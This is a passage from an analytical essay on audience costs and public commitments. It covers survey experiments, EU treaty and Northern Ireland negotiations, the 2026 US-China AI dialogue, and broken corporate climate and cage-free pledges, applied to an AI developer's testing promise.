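The original study behind that comparison, *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016), argued that Tomz's design mixes two reactions. People may dislike a leader for saying one thing and doing another, which is the inconsistency that audience cost theory is about. Or they may dislike a leader for threatening war at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a *belligerence cost*. A respondent who hates all threats of war will rate the president lower in the empty-threat version even if broken promises don't bother that respondent.

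The distinction matters in a negotiation because a leader incurs the belligerence cost by making the threat. Once talks start, that cost is the same whatever the leader does next, so it gives the leader no reason to hold firm. The same would be true of investors who thought a developer's eight-week testing promise foolish from the day it appeared. Their displeasure would lower the company's share price, but it wouldn't make the managers less willing to sign a five-week contract, and it might make them more willing.

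Levy and colleagues found little sign of a general dislike of threats. The president who threatened and then fought had 53% approval, against 51% for the one who promised to stay out and did, although these cases differ in outcome as well as in the threat. An average can also hide opposite reactions. In the seven-country study, belligerence costs varied widely between countries, even in direction. Respondents' hawkishness made little difference to the total penalty for an empty threat, but it did matter once researchers separated belligerence from inconsistency. The same retreat can therefore anger two groups for different reasons, and only the anger at inconsistency makes it harder for the leader to back down.

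Another possibility is that voters are judging the leader's competence. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticised earlier experiments for failing to separate different reactions and attributed most of the measured penalty to perceived incompetence. One of the researchers wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that voters care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader manages the country's reputation, and that existing studies therefore overestimate audience costs.

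Levy and colleagues' follow-up questions produced more mixed results. Backing out of a threat raised the share of respondents who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8. Yet both kinds of reversal raised the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe American promises in future by more than 30 points. So people can lose faith in a leader's word without thinking the leader incompetent. The researchers advised caution, because respondents may have understood the questions differently.

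An incompetence penalty counts as an audience cost only if voters think the president was foolish to make a promise and then abandon it. If they think the decision to stay out was itself a mistake, a president who had said nothing would suffer too. In both cases, voters who are judging competence should be fairly easy to satisfy with a good explanation, and easier than voters who simply dislike broken promises.

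### Good reasons for a retreat

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) tested the effect of explanations by having a president cite new information as the reason for dropping a threat. This president's approval was 39%, compared with 33% for a president who had never got involved. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the usual penalty for backing down.

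Levy and colleagues used the same explanation and found an even stronger effect. When the president who backed out cited new information, approval rose 36 points, from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than for a president who stayed out all along. Voters seem to have liked a president who was ready to fight but wise enough not to. The same explanation raised approval of the president who backed in by only 10 points, enough to bring it roughly level with approval of a president who had threatened force and used it.

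Part of the difference may come from what people assume when they aren't given a reason. Respondents were 8 points more likely to believe that a president had acted on new information if the president backed in rather than out. If people already assume that a leader who enters a war has learned something new, telling them so has less effect. But Levy and colleagues called the asymmetry surprising and left it for others to explain.

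An explanation this effective would greatly help a developer that wanted to sign the five-week contract. Its managers could say that new research had shown five weeks of testing to be enough. But the explanation in the survey was unusually convincing, because respondents read both that new information pointed against the original policy and that military experts agreed with the change. A follow-up survey tested the two separately and found that each reduced the penalty, new intelligence slightly more than expert agreement. Nobody in either version of the story disputed the president's account. A developer's engineers might well dispute the managers' account, and customers would then have to decide whom to believe.

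But if a plausible excuse removes most of the penalty, a public promise binds only a leader who has no such excuse. The other side in a negotiation can work this out too. A customer who thinks the developer could easily find a technical excuse for shorter tests has little reason to treat the eight-week promise as a firm limit.

### Compromise

Most negotiations end in compromise, and the bargaining models assume that the audience punishes a leader for every step away from the original demand. *The Power of Compromise* (Brutger 2020) used survey experiments on security and economic disputes to test how the public reacts to leaders who settle for less than they demanded.

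Brutger found that leaders who propose a compromise themselves can reduce or even eliminate the resulting loss of approval and reputation. He calls this "proposal power" and concludes that leaders who use it have considerable flexibility to settle. Liberal audiences also supported compromise more than others did, which gives Republican presidents in the United States more room to compromise.

Suppose the invented developer and its customer are likely to agree on seven weeks of testing, with extra tests by an outside laboratory. If the result carries over, the developer should announce that plan as its own idea before the customer demands it. The final contract would be the same, but the developer's engineers would be less likely to see it as a surrender. This is an easy way to recover negotiating flexibility. The result also casts doubt on the models' assumption that φ is fixed, since the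 same shortfall can bring different penalties depending on how it came about.

Brutger regarded surveys as a hard test for this argument. In the supplement to his article, he noted that audience costs are most likely to appear in a survey experiment, because the threat and the retreat come close together and respondents can't miss the contradiction. If proposing a compromise softens the penalty even there, it should work at least as well when months separate the promise from the deal. But the same observation makes every penalty in this section a less reliable guide to real life, where people may have forgotten the promise or never heard of it.

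### From approval to decisions

How much a 22-point drop affects a leader's decision depends on how much approval the leader would lose by choosing differently. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that earlier work compared backing down only with staying out from the start. A leader who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting, and fighting also loses approval. If fighting would lose more, the leader still has a reason to back down, and the other side has a reason to doubt the threat. Trager and Vavreck therefore estimated the penalties for the different outcomes and found that the penalty for backing down can be very large compared with the approval lost by fighting.

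Likewise, a penalty would stop the developer from signing the five-week contract only if it exceeded the gain from the deal. Surveys measure disapproval in approval points, which can't be compared directly with that gain. They can show that an audience reacts to a broken promise, but the developer's managers would also need to know how many disapproving customers will cancel and how many disapproving engineers will leave.

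### The missing historical cases

If audiences punish empty threats, historians should be able to find leaders who suffered for them. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945 and found no evidence of audience costs in any of them. Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to be held to. The public cares more about the policy itself than about whether it matches earlier statements, and it cares about the country's honour whether or not the leader made a threat. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found no sign of audience costs either.

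Snyder and Borghard also pointed out that apparent examples often involve a hawkish public. A leader who stands firm in front of such a public may fear being caught bluffing, or may be giving voters the tough policy they want. The most convincing case would be a public that opposed military action and still punished the leader for not carrying out a threat. In the AI example, that would be customers who wanted the model in five weeks, got it, and still cancelled their contracts because the developer had promised eight weeks of testing.

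Other research compares types of government. Fearon had expected democracies to have stronger audiences, so their threats should work better. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, argued that the standard datasets couldn't test this. They compiled their own record of military threats and found no relationship between a country's type of government and whether its threats succeeded.

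The usual reply to the historians comes from Kenneth Schultz's *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). The historical record is biased because leaders who expect a large penalty avoid making threats they may have to abandon. This kind of bias, called a *selection effect*, also affects the record of broken company promises.

A hypothetical example shows how studying only the leaders who backed down can understate the penalty for doing so. Suppose 100 leaders have each made a threat, and each would lose 15 points of approval by fighting. Half would lose 5 points by backing down, and the other half would lose 30. The first 50 back down and the rest fight. A historian who studies the 50 retreats will find an average penalty of 5 points and may conclude that voters hardly care. The average across all 100 leaders would be 17.5 points, but the historian never observes the 30-point penalties because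 leaders fought to avoid them.

Schultz's argument is sound, but it can protect the theory from almost any evidence. If no leader ever suffers for an empty threat, the penalty may be so severe that leaders always avoid it, or it may not exist. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco noted in a summary of their 2018 article that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Papers and diaries should help, since leaders who stood firm because they feared punishment at home should have mentioned it to somebody. Trachtenberg's failure to find the mechanism in a dozen crises is therefore stronger evidence against the theory than a shortage of punished leaders. Schlesinger and Levy's (2021) study of Britain in the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–4 raises a further difficulty for Schultz, because leaders may be unaware of audience costs and so unable to act to avoid them.

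Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to address the problem with a mathematical model of escalating disputes in which governments anticipate the penalty for backing down. They then estimated, for each country, the audience costs that would best explain its real disputes. In their estimates, higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, which runs against the idea that leaders with severe audiences keep quiet. The prospect of punishment commits the country to standing firm and pushes the opponent to give way. Severe penalties would still be rare in the record, because such a country seldom has to retreat. The estimates depend on the model being right, but they suggest that a developer with a watchful workforce might make more public promises than its rivals, and make them to gain bargaining leverage.

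### From presidents to companies

The survey results are most useful to a developer for showing the direction of people's reactions. People often rate leaders lower for contradicting themselves, even when the outcome is the same, but the penalty is smaller when the leader has a good reason. Neither reaction obviously depends on the subject being war, although the surveys' figures can't be assumed to hold for AI developers.

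Experiments that ask respondents to judge an imaginary president with no history may not show how they would judge a real one. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested this by naming the leader. Respondents from both American parties punished Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president for backing down after a threat. A president could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in the national interest. A company that backed down from a safety commitment might similarly lose some goodwill among people who like it, but these results concern military threats by politicians.

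A technical promise is harder to judge than a military one. Everyone in the surveys could tell whether the United States had sent troops, but an expert may need weeks to establish whether a developer has "adequately tested" a model, and the company holds most of the evidence. Survey respondents also lose nothing by disapproving, while customers and engineers who act on their disapproval may lose something themselves. However, a company's staff know its promises far better than most voters know a president's statements. Losing a few dozen of them can hurt the company more than a general fall in public opinion, and surveys of the general public can't measure that penalty.

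Voters may also be less inclined to punish a broken promise that benefits them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered whether the United States could reassure its adversaries by promising not to use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking such a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. They also thought the gains could be so large that ordinary audience costs would not deter a government from breaking the promise, even if voters did object.

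Investors who stand to profit from a broken safety promise are in the position of those voters. People who might suffer from an unsafe model are more like the foreign adversary, in that the promise exists to protect them, but many of them are also customers or voters who can punish the company or press a government to do so. The experiments on backing in don't cover this case. Their respondents judged a promise to keep their own country out of a war. Breaking it would put American soldiers at risk but would also help a country under attack. People put at risk when a developer cuts its testing short have no comparable reason to approve.

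## Public positions in international negotiations, including those on AI

Survey experiments measure how people judge a leader who backs down, but not whether taking a public position gets the leader a better deal. The talks on the European Union's Constitutional Treaty are a rare case where researchers could test this, because twenty-five governments negotiated the same text at the same time and researchers had data on what each government and its voters wanted.

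### Referendums and the EU treaty

Every country had to ratify the treaty, which a convention of politicians drafted and governments then changed in negotiations at an intergovernmental conference that ended in June 2004. By then, eight governments had announced referendums, and Ireland's rules required one anyway. A referendum gives voters a veto, so the other governments have a reason to offer terms that a sceptical electorate will accept. A referendum should help a government negotiate only if its voters are sceptical and the other governments know about the vote while they can still change the text.

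Hug and Schulz (2007) tested this idea in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*. They took governments' positions from a survey of experts and voters' positions from the EU's regular opinion polls. They estimated national parties' positions by using a computer to compare the wording of their manifestos with that of the treaties. This let them place governments, voters and parties on a common map with the existing treaties, the convention's draft and the final text. They measured each government's success mainly by how far the six issues that changed during the conference had moved towards its position.

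The nine countries with referendums gained 1.11 points on average and the other sixteen gained 0.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the issues each government considered vital, the referendum countries did slightly worse. But when Hug and Schulz took account of what voters wanted, they found that referendum countries whose voters preferred the existing treaties gained much more than those whose voters supported change. Voters' views made little difference in the countries without referendums.

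Hug and Schulz saw this as considerable support for their hypothesis, but nine countries are very few. The estimated effect of voters' views was 16.2 units stronger in the referendum countries, with a standard error of 17.8, so the data can't establish that the two groups differed. Treating each country's result on each issue as a separate observation gave firmer evidence, especially where parliament was also likely to oppose the treaty. But on vital issues, governments with sceptical voters did better whether or not they had called a referendum. When Hug and Schulz instead measured how far the final text had moved from the draft on their map, the expected advantage disappeared. The evidence that sceptical voters help a negotiator is therefore better than the evidence that announcing a referendum helps.

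A referendum also differs from an audience cost because voters who reject a treaty prevent it from taking effect. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected the EU's constitutional treaty and effectively killed it. France had announced its referendum in July 2004, after the negotiations were over, so it took on the risk of rejection too late to gain any leverage.

*Public commitment strategies in intergovernmental negotiations on the EU Constitutional Treaty* (Dorussen, Lenz and Ward, 2007) examines governments' open challenges to parts of the draft treaty during the same conference, which are closer to a public promise. Governments were most likely to commit themselves publicly when their voters disliked the treaty and many of those voters were still undecided. Other governments generally accommodated these commitments quickly. They were less likely to change the text for a government whose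 voters were fairly positive, or negative and already decided. When voters were negative and decided, a public statement made deadlock more likely.

Firmly hostile voters were less useful to a government than wavering ones, possibly because everyone already knew about the firm opposition. If so, a public statement added no information, and any issue still in dispute was one on which the other governments had already refused to move. Where many voters were undecided, a public fight might have turned them against the treaty, which gave the other governments a reason to settle early. Dorussen and colleagues also found that governments were selective about which issues they fought over in public, so the quick concessions don't show that a government could have won on any issue by going public.

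### Weapons and the Good Friday Agreement

In Northern Ireland, two sides made incompatible public demands and still reached an agreement. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought British rule for 25 years when it declared a ceasefire in August 1994. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, wanted to join talks on the region's future. In March 1995 the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, Patrick Mayhew, announced that the IRA would have to give up some of its weapons first. The IRA refused to give up any before a settlement, and many of its members would have seen doing so as surrender. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, would have accused the British government of betrayal if it had dropped the demand. Prime Minister John Major had a small majority in Parliament and could not easily do without their votes.

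The British and Irish governments asked an international panel under George Mitchell, a former American senator, to look for a solution. In January 1996 the panel concluded that the paramilitary groups would not disarm before talks and suggested that they disarm partly during them. This proposal allowed the two sides to bargain over timing, in a dispute that had seemed to be only about whether the IRA disarmed first. Major instead emphasized holding an election to choose the negotiators. In February the IRA ended its ceasefire by bombing London's Docklands, killing two people.

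The parties began to change their positions after Tony Blair won the 1997 British election. His majority was so large that he did not need unionist votes, and it was his predecessor who had demanded that the IRA disarm before Sinn Féin could join the talks. The IRA renewed its ceasefire in July, and Sinn Féin joined the talks in September while the IRA still held its weapons. The British and Irish governments set up an independent commission under a Canadian general to oversee disarmament, so that the IRA would not have to surrender its weapons to the British army.

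In the agreement of April 1998, the parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years. Sinn Féin, which insisted that it was separate from the IRA, could sign this without promising anything on the IRA's behalf. On the same day, Blair wrote to the unionist leader David Trimble that disarmament should begin straight away. Each side could therefore give its supporters a different account of what it had signed.

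This postponed the argument about weapons but did not end it. Trimble's party at first refused to share power with Sinn Féin until the IRA disarmed, so the new government took office only in December 1999, and the British government suspended it ten weeks later. The IRA missed the two-year deadline, gave up its first weapons in October 2001 and finished disarming in 2005. But because the agreement set a deadline and the commission reported on progress, people could see that the IRA was late and, eventually, that it had complied.

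### Talking in private

Before the ceasefire, British officials had exchanged secret messages with the IRA's leaders through intermediaries for about three years. In November 1993, Major told the House of Commons that talking to Sinn Féin's leader and the IRA would "turn my stomach". Four weeks later, a newspaper revealed the contacts. Most MPs still supported the government, and the ceasefire followed nine months later.

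Secrecy let each side explore terms that its supporters might have punished it for mentioning, but it also left the public unable to judge what had happened. The British published a message, supposedly from the IRA, saying that the conflict was over and asking for advice on how to end it. Republican leaders denied having sent it. The prime minister had also publicly ruled out talks with the IRA when his officials were already in contact with it.

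A secret concession can also mislead later negotiators. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. His brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, as long as Moscow kept the bargain secret. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, acknowledged decades later that the secrecy had led colleagues, allies and successors to believe that standing firm had been enough.

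Private talks are better for finding a deal than for making it last, because they leave no audience to penalise a breach. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a standard example of "cheap talk", meaning statements that negotiators can make without giving anything up and that are therefore weak evidence of commitment. Negotiators can reduce this problem by bargaining in private and publishing the result.

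### When an election rewards refusal

A leader may also refuse a good deal because signing it would remove a reason to vote for that leader. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, derived this from a model in which a foreign power offers cooperation in exchange for concessions, before and after an election. In their running example, a dovish politician would accept concessions of two thirds on a scale from 0 to 1, while a hawkish politician would accept no more than one third.

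Suppose the hawk is in office and refuses to sign anything before the election. If she wins, the foreign power can get concessions of only one third, but if the dove wins, it can get two thirds. Voters who look ahead and want small concessions will therefore prefer the hawk. If she signs the moderate deal instead, neither politician will have a reason to abandon it, so it will survive whoever wins. Signing therefore gets her country a reasonable deal but removes her advantage over the dove.

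The table gives her chance of re-election, calculated from the model's example, when the race is otherwise even and the typical voter shares her views. Voters who look back judge only whether the deal has made them better off than no deal would have.

| What the hawk does before the election | Voters look back | Voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Signs nothing | 50% | 83% |
| Signs the moderate deal | 64% | 50% |
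| Signs the costly deal | 31% | 94% |

The moderate deal is worth about 0.14 to the hawk in each period. If voters look ahead and she cares equally about both periods, she will refuse it whenever holding office is worth more than about 0.58 to her. She may even sign the costly deal, because voters would then need her to renegotiate it. Unlike the dove, she could credibly threaten to leave it after the election.

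Melnick and Smith use the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to illustrate two kinds of voter. A voter looking back would have asked whether the deal was better than letting Iran continue its programme. A voter looking ahead who wanted harsher terms had a reason to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, because he was willing to abandon the deal, as he did in May 2018.

Nobody in the model punishes a politician for breaking a promise, yet the hawk still gains by refusing the moderate deal. A leader's rejection of a sensible agreement shortly before an election is therefore not enough to show that an earlier public commitment was responsible. The figures also depend on voters caring a great deal about the agreement. If they cared a tenth as much, the hawk would gain only about three percentage points by refusing, and few elections are decided by an agreement about AI.

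### "No brakes" and a dialogue with two names

President Trump took a firm public position on AI at almost the same time as his government reached an agreement on it with China. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). On 29 September, when he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

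The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the U.S. announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese release, in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), used the name "China-US AI dialogue" but otherwise described much the same agreement, with a next round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents.

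The Trump administration uses its preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, so the two names probably differ only in presentation. Using both allowed Trump to keep his own term at home without requiring Beijing to adopt it. The difference could cause trouble if "super intelligence" covered only the most advanced systems and "AI" covered all of them.

The gaps in the arrangement are more important. InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He thought each government would first have to require its companies to report serious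 incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

Governments can warn each other about accidents and compare testing methods without slowing any company down, so neither measure conflicts with Trump's promise not to put the brakes on AI. A joint limit on the size of training runs, or an agreed pause, would clearly break that promise. A shared minimum testing period before release is harder to classify, because it might delay only some models. Trump's statements therefore made the most ambitious agreements more politically damaging for him, but the talks concerned measures that the statements did not cover.

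It is unclear whether the statements kept anything out of the negotiations. There is no public evidence that Beijing offered a mutual slowdown and that Trump refused it because he feared his audience. He may not have wanted one. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the limited results might be close to the most that the relationship could accommodate. He argued that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. That rivalry would have made a slowdown difficult even if Trump had said nothing.

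### What happened in November

The next step was a summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reported. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

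Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article did not mention a military agreement or a session of the new dialogue.

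Bessent's wording left the scope of the agreement unclear. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human involvement would violate the first statement but might be allowed under the second. He also did not specify whether a person must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

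Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but only one government has described it as an agreement. If China later deploys an autonomous weapon, American officials could accuse it of breaking a promise, and Chinese officials could reply that their government never published such a promise.

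The vague terms left room for a deal, as vague terms had in Northern Ireland, and let Bessent present it as compatible with competition. He said that requiring human involvement in launching major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". But the Good Friday Agreement had a deadline and an outside commission, so people could tell whether the IRA had complied. The two governments have announced nothing comparable for the incident channel or for military AI. A leader who has not clearly said what would count as a breach keeps a great deal of flexibility in negotiations, but that also leaves the other side with little to rely on.

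The American midterm elections also fell between the two summits, and Trump's party lost ground. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told the state-run Global Times that this had not changed Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). George Chen, a consultant, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A farm deal could also help Trump in agricultural states after the losses. An AI agreement offered less immediate political benefit, which may explain its slow progress just as well as any public vow does. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

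### Promising restraint with powerful AI

Talking and sending warnings require little trust, but much more would be needed for the promise that Patell and Guest examined, in which the United States would commit never to use powerful AI to threaten an adversary's survival. They call this strategy *restraint*. It is meant to prevent a war in which China or another adversary attacks first because it expects AI to make the United States unbeatable. They think such an advantage may not be possible, but an adversary might still attack out of fear that it is.

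The gains from aggression could outweigh ordinary audience costs, and an adversary would know that. Suppose that a president would lose 10 units of political support and reputation by breaking the promise, but that dominating the adversary would be worth 100. An aggressive president would make the promise, wait until the AI was ready and then break it. A peaceful president would make the same promise, so the adversary would learn little from it.

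Patell and Guest identify two reasons why this problem is worse for AI than for ordinary promises. First, the balance of power may change after the promise. Other countries usually punish a government that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a government with overwhelming AI might no longer need them. If AI also made the United States vastly richer, a financial penalty that seems enormous today could become trivial. Second, intentions may change. The president who makes the promise may be sincere, but a successor may not be. One American president signed an agreement with Iran, and the next abandoned it. Even the president who made the promise may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

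Spending money in advance would not solve the problem, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack, and so would also pay for the same reassuring gesture. Patell and Guest think audience costs would still have some effect, because a president might rather lead a prosperous and respected country than rule over a hostile world. They also cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. But they consider these costs too small to make the promise believable on their own.

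They see more potential in arrangements that make aggression directly expensive or technically difficult. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, although the sum might have to be impractically large. Developers could also build AI systems that lacked the relevant abilities or refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals fully reliable, and an adversary would still have to be convinced that no secret system existed. The Shenzhen understanding would not reassure an adversary in this way even if both sides fully complied, since a human could order the attack.

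Reassuring an adversary is easier if it is already uncertain about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20% chance that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage, and a 30% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy their state. Together, these estimates imply a 6% risk of destruction. If the leaders would consider a preventive attack only above 5%, lowering the second estimate to 15% would reduce the risk to 3%, enough to deter them. Even a partly believable promise could contribute to that reduction, particularly alongside other measures.

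Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, including regular diplomacy, which lets each government renew its assurances and learn whether the other believes them. Public statements for a domestic audience can undermine those assurances. When an American president vows never to slow AI development, investors may hear a promise of growth, while Chinese officials may hear that the United States intends to gain the advantage they fear.

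## What broken public promises cost companies outside AI

Company managers' pay and their next job depend on what other people think of their judgement. Ferreira and Rezende (2007), in *Corporate strategy and information disclosure*, modelled managers who can reveal a strategic plan either to some of the firm's partners alone or to outsiders as well. Managers who tell outsiders become reluctant to change their minds later, which may lead them to choose projects inefficiently. But disclosure also gives partners a strong incentive to invest in things that are useful only under the announced strategy.

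### How an announcement can bind a manager

Reputation is the most natural explanation for this reluctance. Suppose half of all managers are skilled and choose the better of two testing methods 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. The head of testing at an AI developer picks one method and announces it. An outside laboratory then spends $3 million on equipment that suits only that method. Six months later, the head of testing learns the other method is better and switching would save the company $5 million, even after it compensated the laboratory.

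If the manager switches methods, outsiders will learn that her first choice was wrong. Out of every 100 managers, 5 skilled ones and 20 unskilled ones make that mistake, so outsiders will lower their estimate of the chance that she is skilled from 50% to 20%. If this would cost her $300,000 in future pay, and her shares in the company would bring her only $50,000 of the saving, she will stick with the worse method.

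If she had told only the laboratory about her plan, she would have made the switch, because almost nobody would have noticed. But the laboratory could have foreseen that and might never have bought the equipment.

The manager in this example bears the whole penalty for changing course but receives only 1% of the gain. Modest harm to one person's reputation can therefore block a deal worth millions to the company. A successor who had no part in the announcement could switch without admitting a mistake, so a promise probably binds less after the person who made it has left. The penalty also depends on outsiders noticing the change, and the record of corporate climate targets suggests that they often don't.

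### Climate targets that disappeared

In 2017, Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

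*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a 2025 study by Lu, Kim and Jiang in *Nature Climate Change*, looked at what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data.

| What happened to the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported that it had met the target | 633 | 61% |
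| The company reported an outcome short of the target | 88 | 8% |
| The researchers could find no outcome | 320 | 31% |

About 12% of the companies that reported an outcome missed their targets. Those that reported no outcome probably did much worse. Columbia News Service reported that the researchers checked 117 of them whose targets covered total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed. If the same were true of all 320 companies that reported no outcome, about 28% of the whole sample would have failed. This estimate is rough because companies with other kinds of target, such as Finnair's limit on emissions relative to output, may have done better or worse.

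Even the companies that reported a failure to CDP said little about it elsewhere. Lu and her colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it. Journalists covered three of the failures, and all three companies had already admitted them in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

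On average, the researchers found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes when companies failed to keep their promises. They also found no significant negative effect on shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or the companies' environmental scores. An average over 88 companies can hide small effects, and some investors may have predicted a failure from earlier emissions data, which would have moved the share price before the deadline. But if investors had cared much about the broken promise itself, it should have shown up in at least one of these measures.

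The three companies in the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* reported that articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz mentioned the failure in the headline. Both companies' shares then fell relative to the market, and both later received shareholder proposals on environmental matters. Two cases can't establish that the headlines caused either result, but they do suggest a bad incentive. A company that openly admits a failure may suffer for it while one that stops mentioning its target escapes, which gives managers who fear the penalty more reason to stay silent than to cut emissions.

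Announcing a target, by contrast, brings an immediate reward. Lu and colleagues found that new targets receive wide media coverage and agencies that rate companies on environmental and social matters view the targets favourably. Alison Taylor, a sustainability expert at New York University, told Trellis that people in the field sometimes admit privately to treating targets as "stealth marketing".

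A company can also weaken a target without dropping it. According to slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Callery and Kim (2020) found that more than half of all disclosed carbon targets change from one year to the next. New targets promised larger total cuts but allowed more time, so the cut required each year became smaller. For example, replacing a 30% cut over ten years with a 40% cut over twenty lowers the average yearly cut from 3 percentage points to 2. By contrast, according to the slides, investors do hold companies to account for relaxing or missing financial targets.

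A promise that a company can quietly drop is also of little use in a negotiation. If a manufacturer cited its 2020 target as the reason for refusing a long-term contract for coal power, the supplier would know that the manufacturer could sign and stop mentioning the target.

Most large American companies still make these promises. According to Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, 84% of companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000. This is consistent with targets bringing praise at the start and little trouble later, though pressure from customers and investors must also explain some of it. The evidence doesn't mean that every target is empty. Most companies in the 2020 sample reported success, perhaps because they had chosen easy targets or wanted to cut emissions anyway.

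Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that targets become more credible where there is a significant price on carbon, because companies then pay for emissions they fail to cut. A company that had promised nothing would pay too, so this is not an audience cost. Lu and her colleagues proposed a remedy tied more closely to the promise. Companies could set dates in advance for reporting on their targets, as they do for earnings, so that investors and journalists would know when to look.

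### Cage-free pledges and the groups that check them

The Open Wing Alliance (2025), a coalition of 84 animal protection organisations, publishes a yearly report that names food companies with global pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens. The coalition calls companies that keep their pledges "Early Birds" and those that stall or conceal what they are doing "Bad Eggs". It warns the laggards about the risk to their reputations.

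By the campaigners' own count, companies had fulfilled 92% of cage-free egg pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier by July 2025, up from 89% a year before, according to Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. The Humane League, which founded the alliance, published her article on its website. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* put the number of companies at 1,147, which implies that about 90 had missed their deadlines.

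The alliance's 92% is better compared with the 61% of climate targets that were confirmed as met than with the 88% success rate among companies that reported an outcome to CDP. The alliance tracks every pledge whose public deadline has passed, so a company can't leave the count by going quiet, and the 61% counts climate targets the same way. Even if the silent companies succeeded as often as the 117 that the researchers could check, the climate rate would rise only to about 72%.

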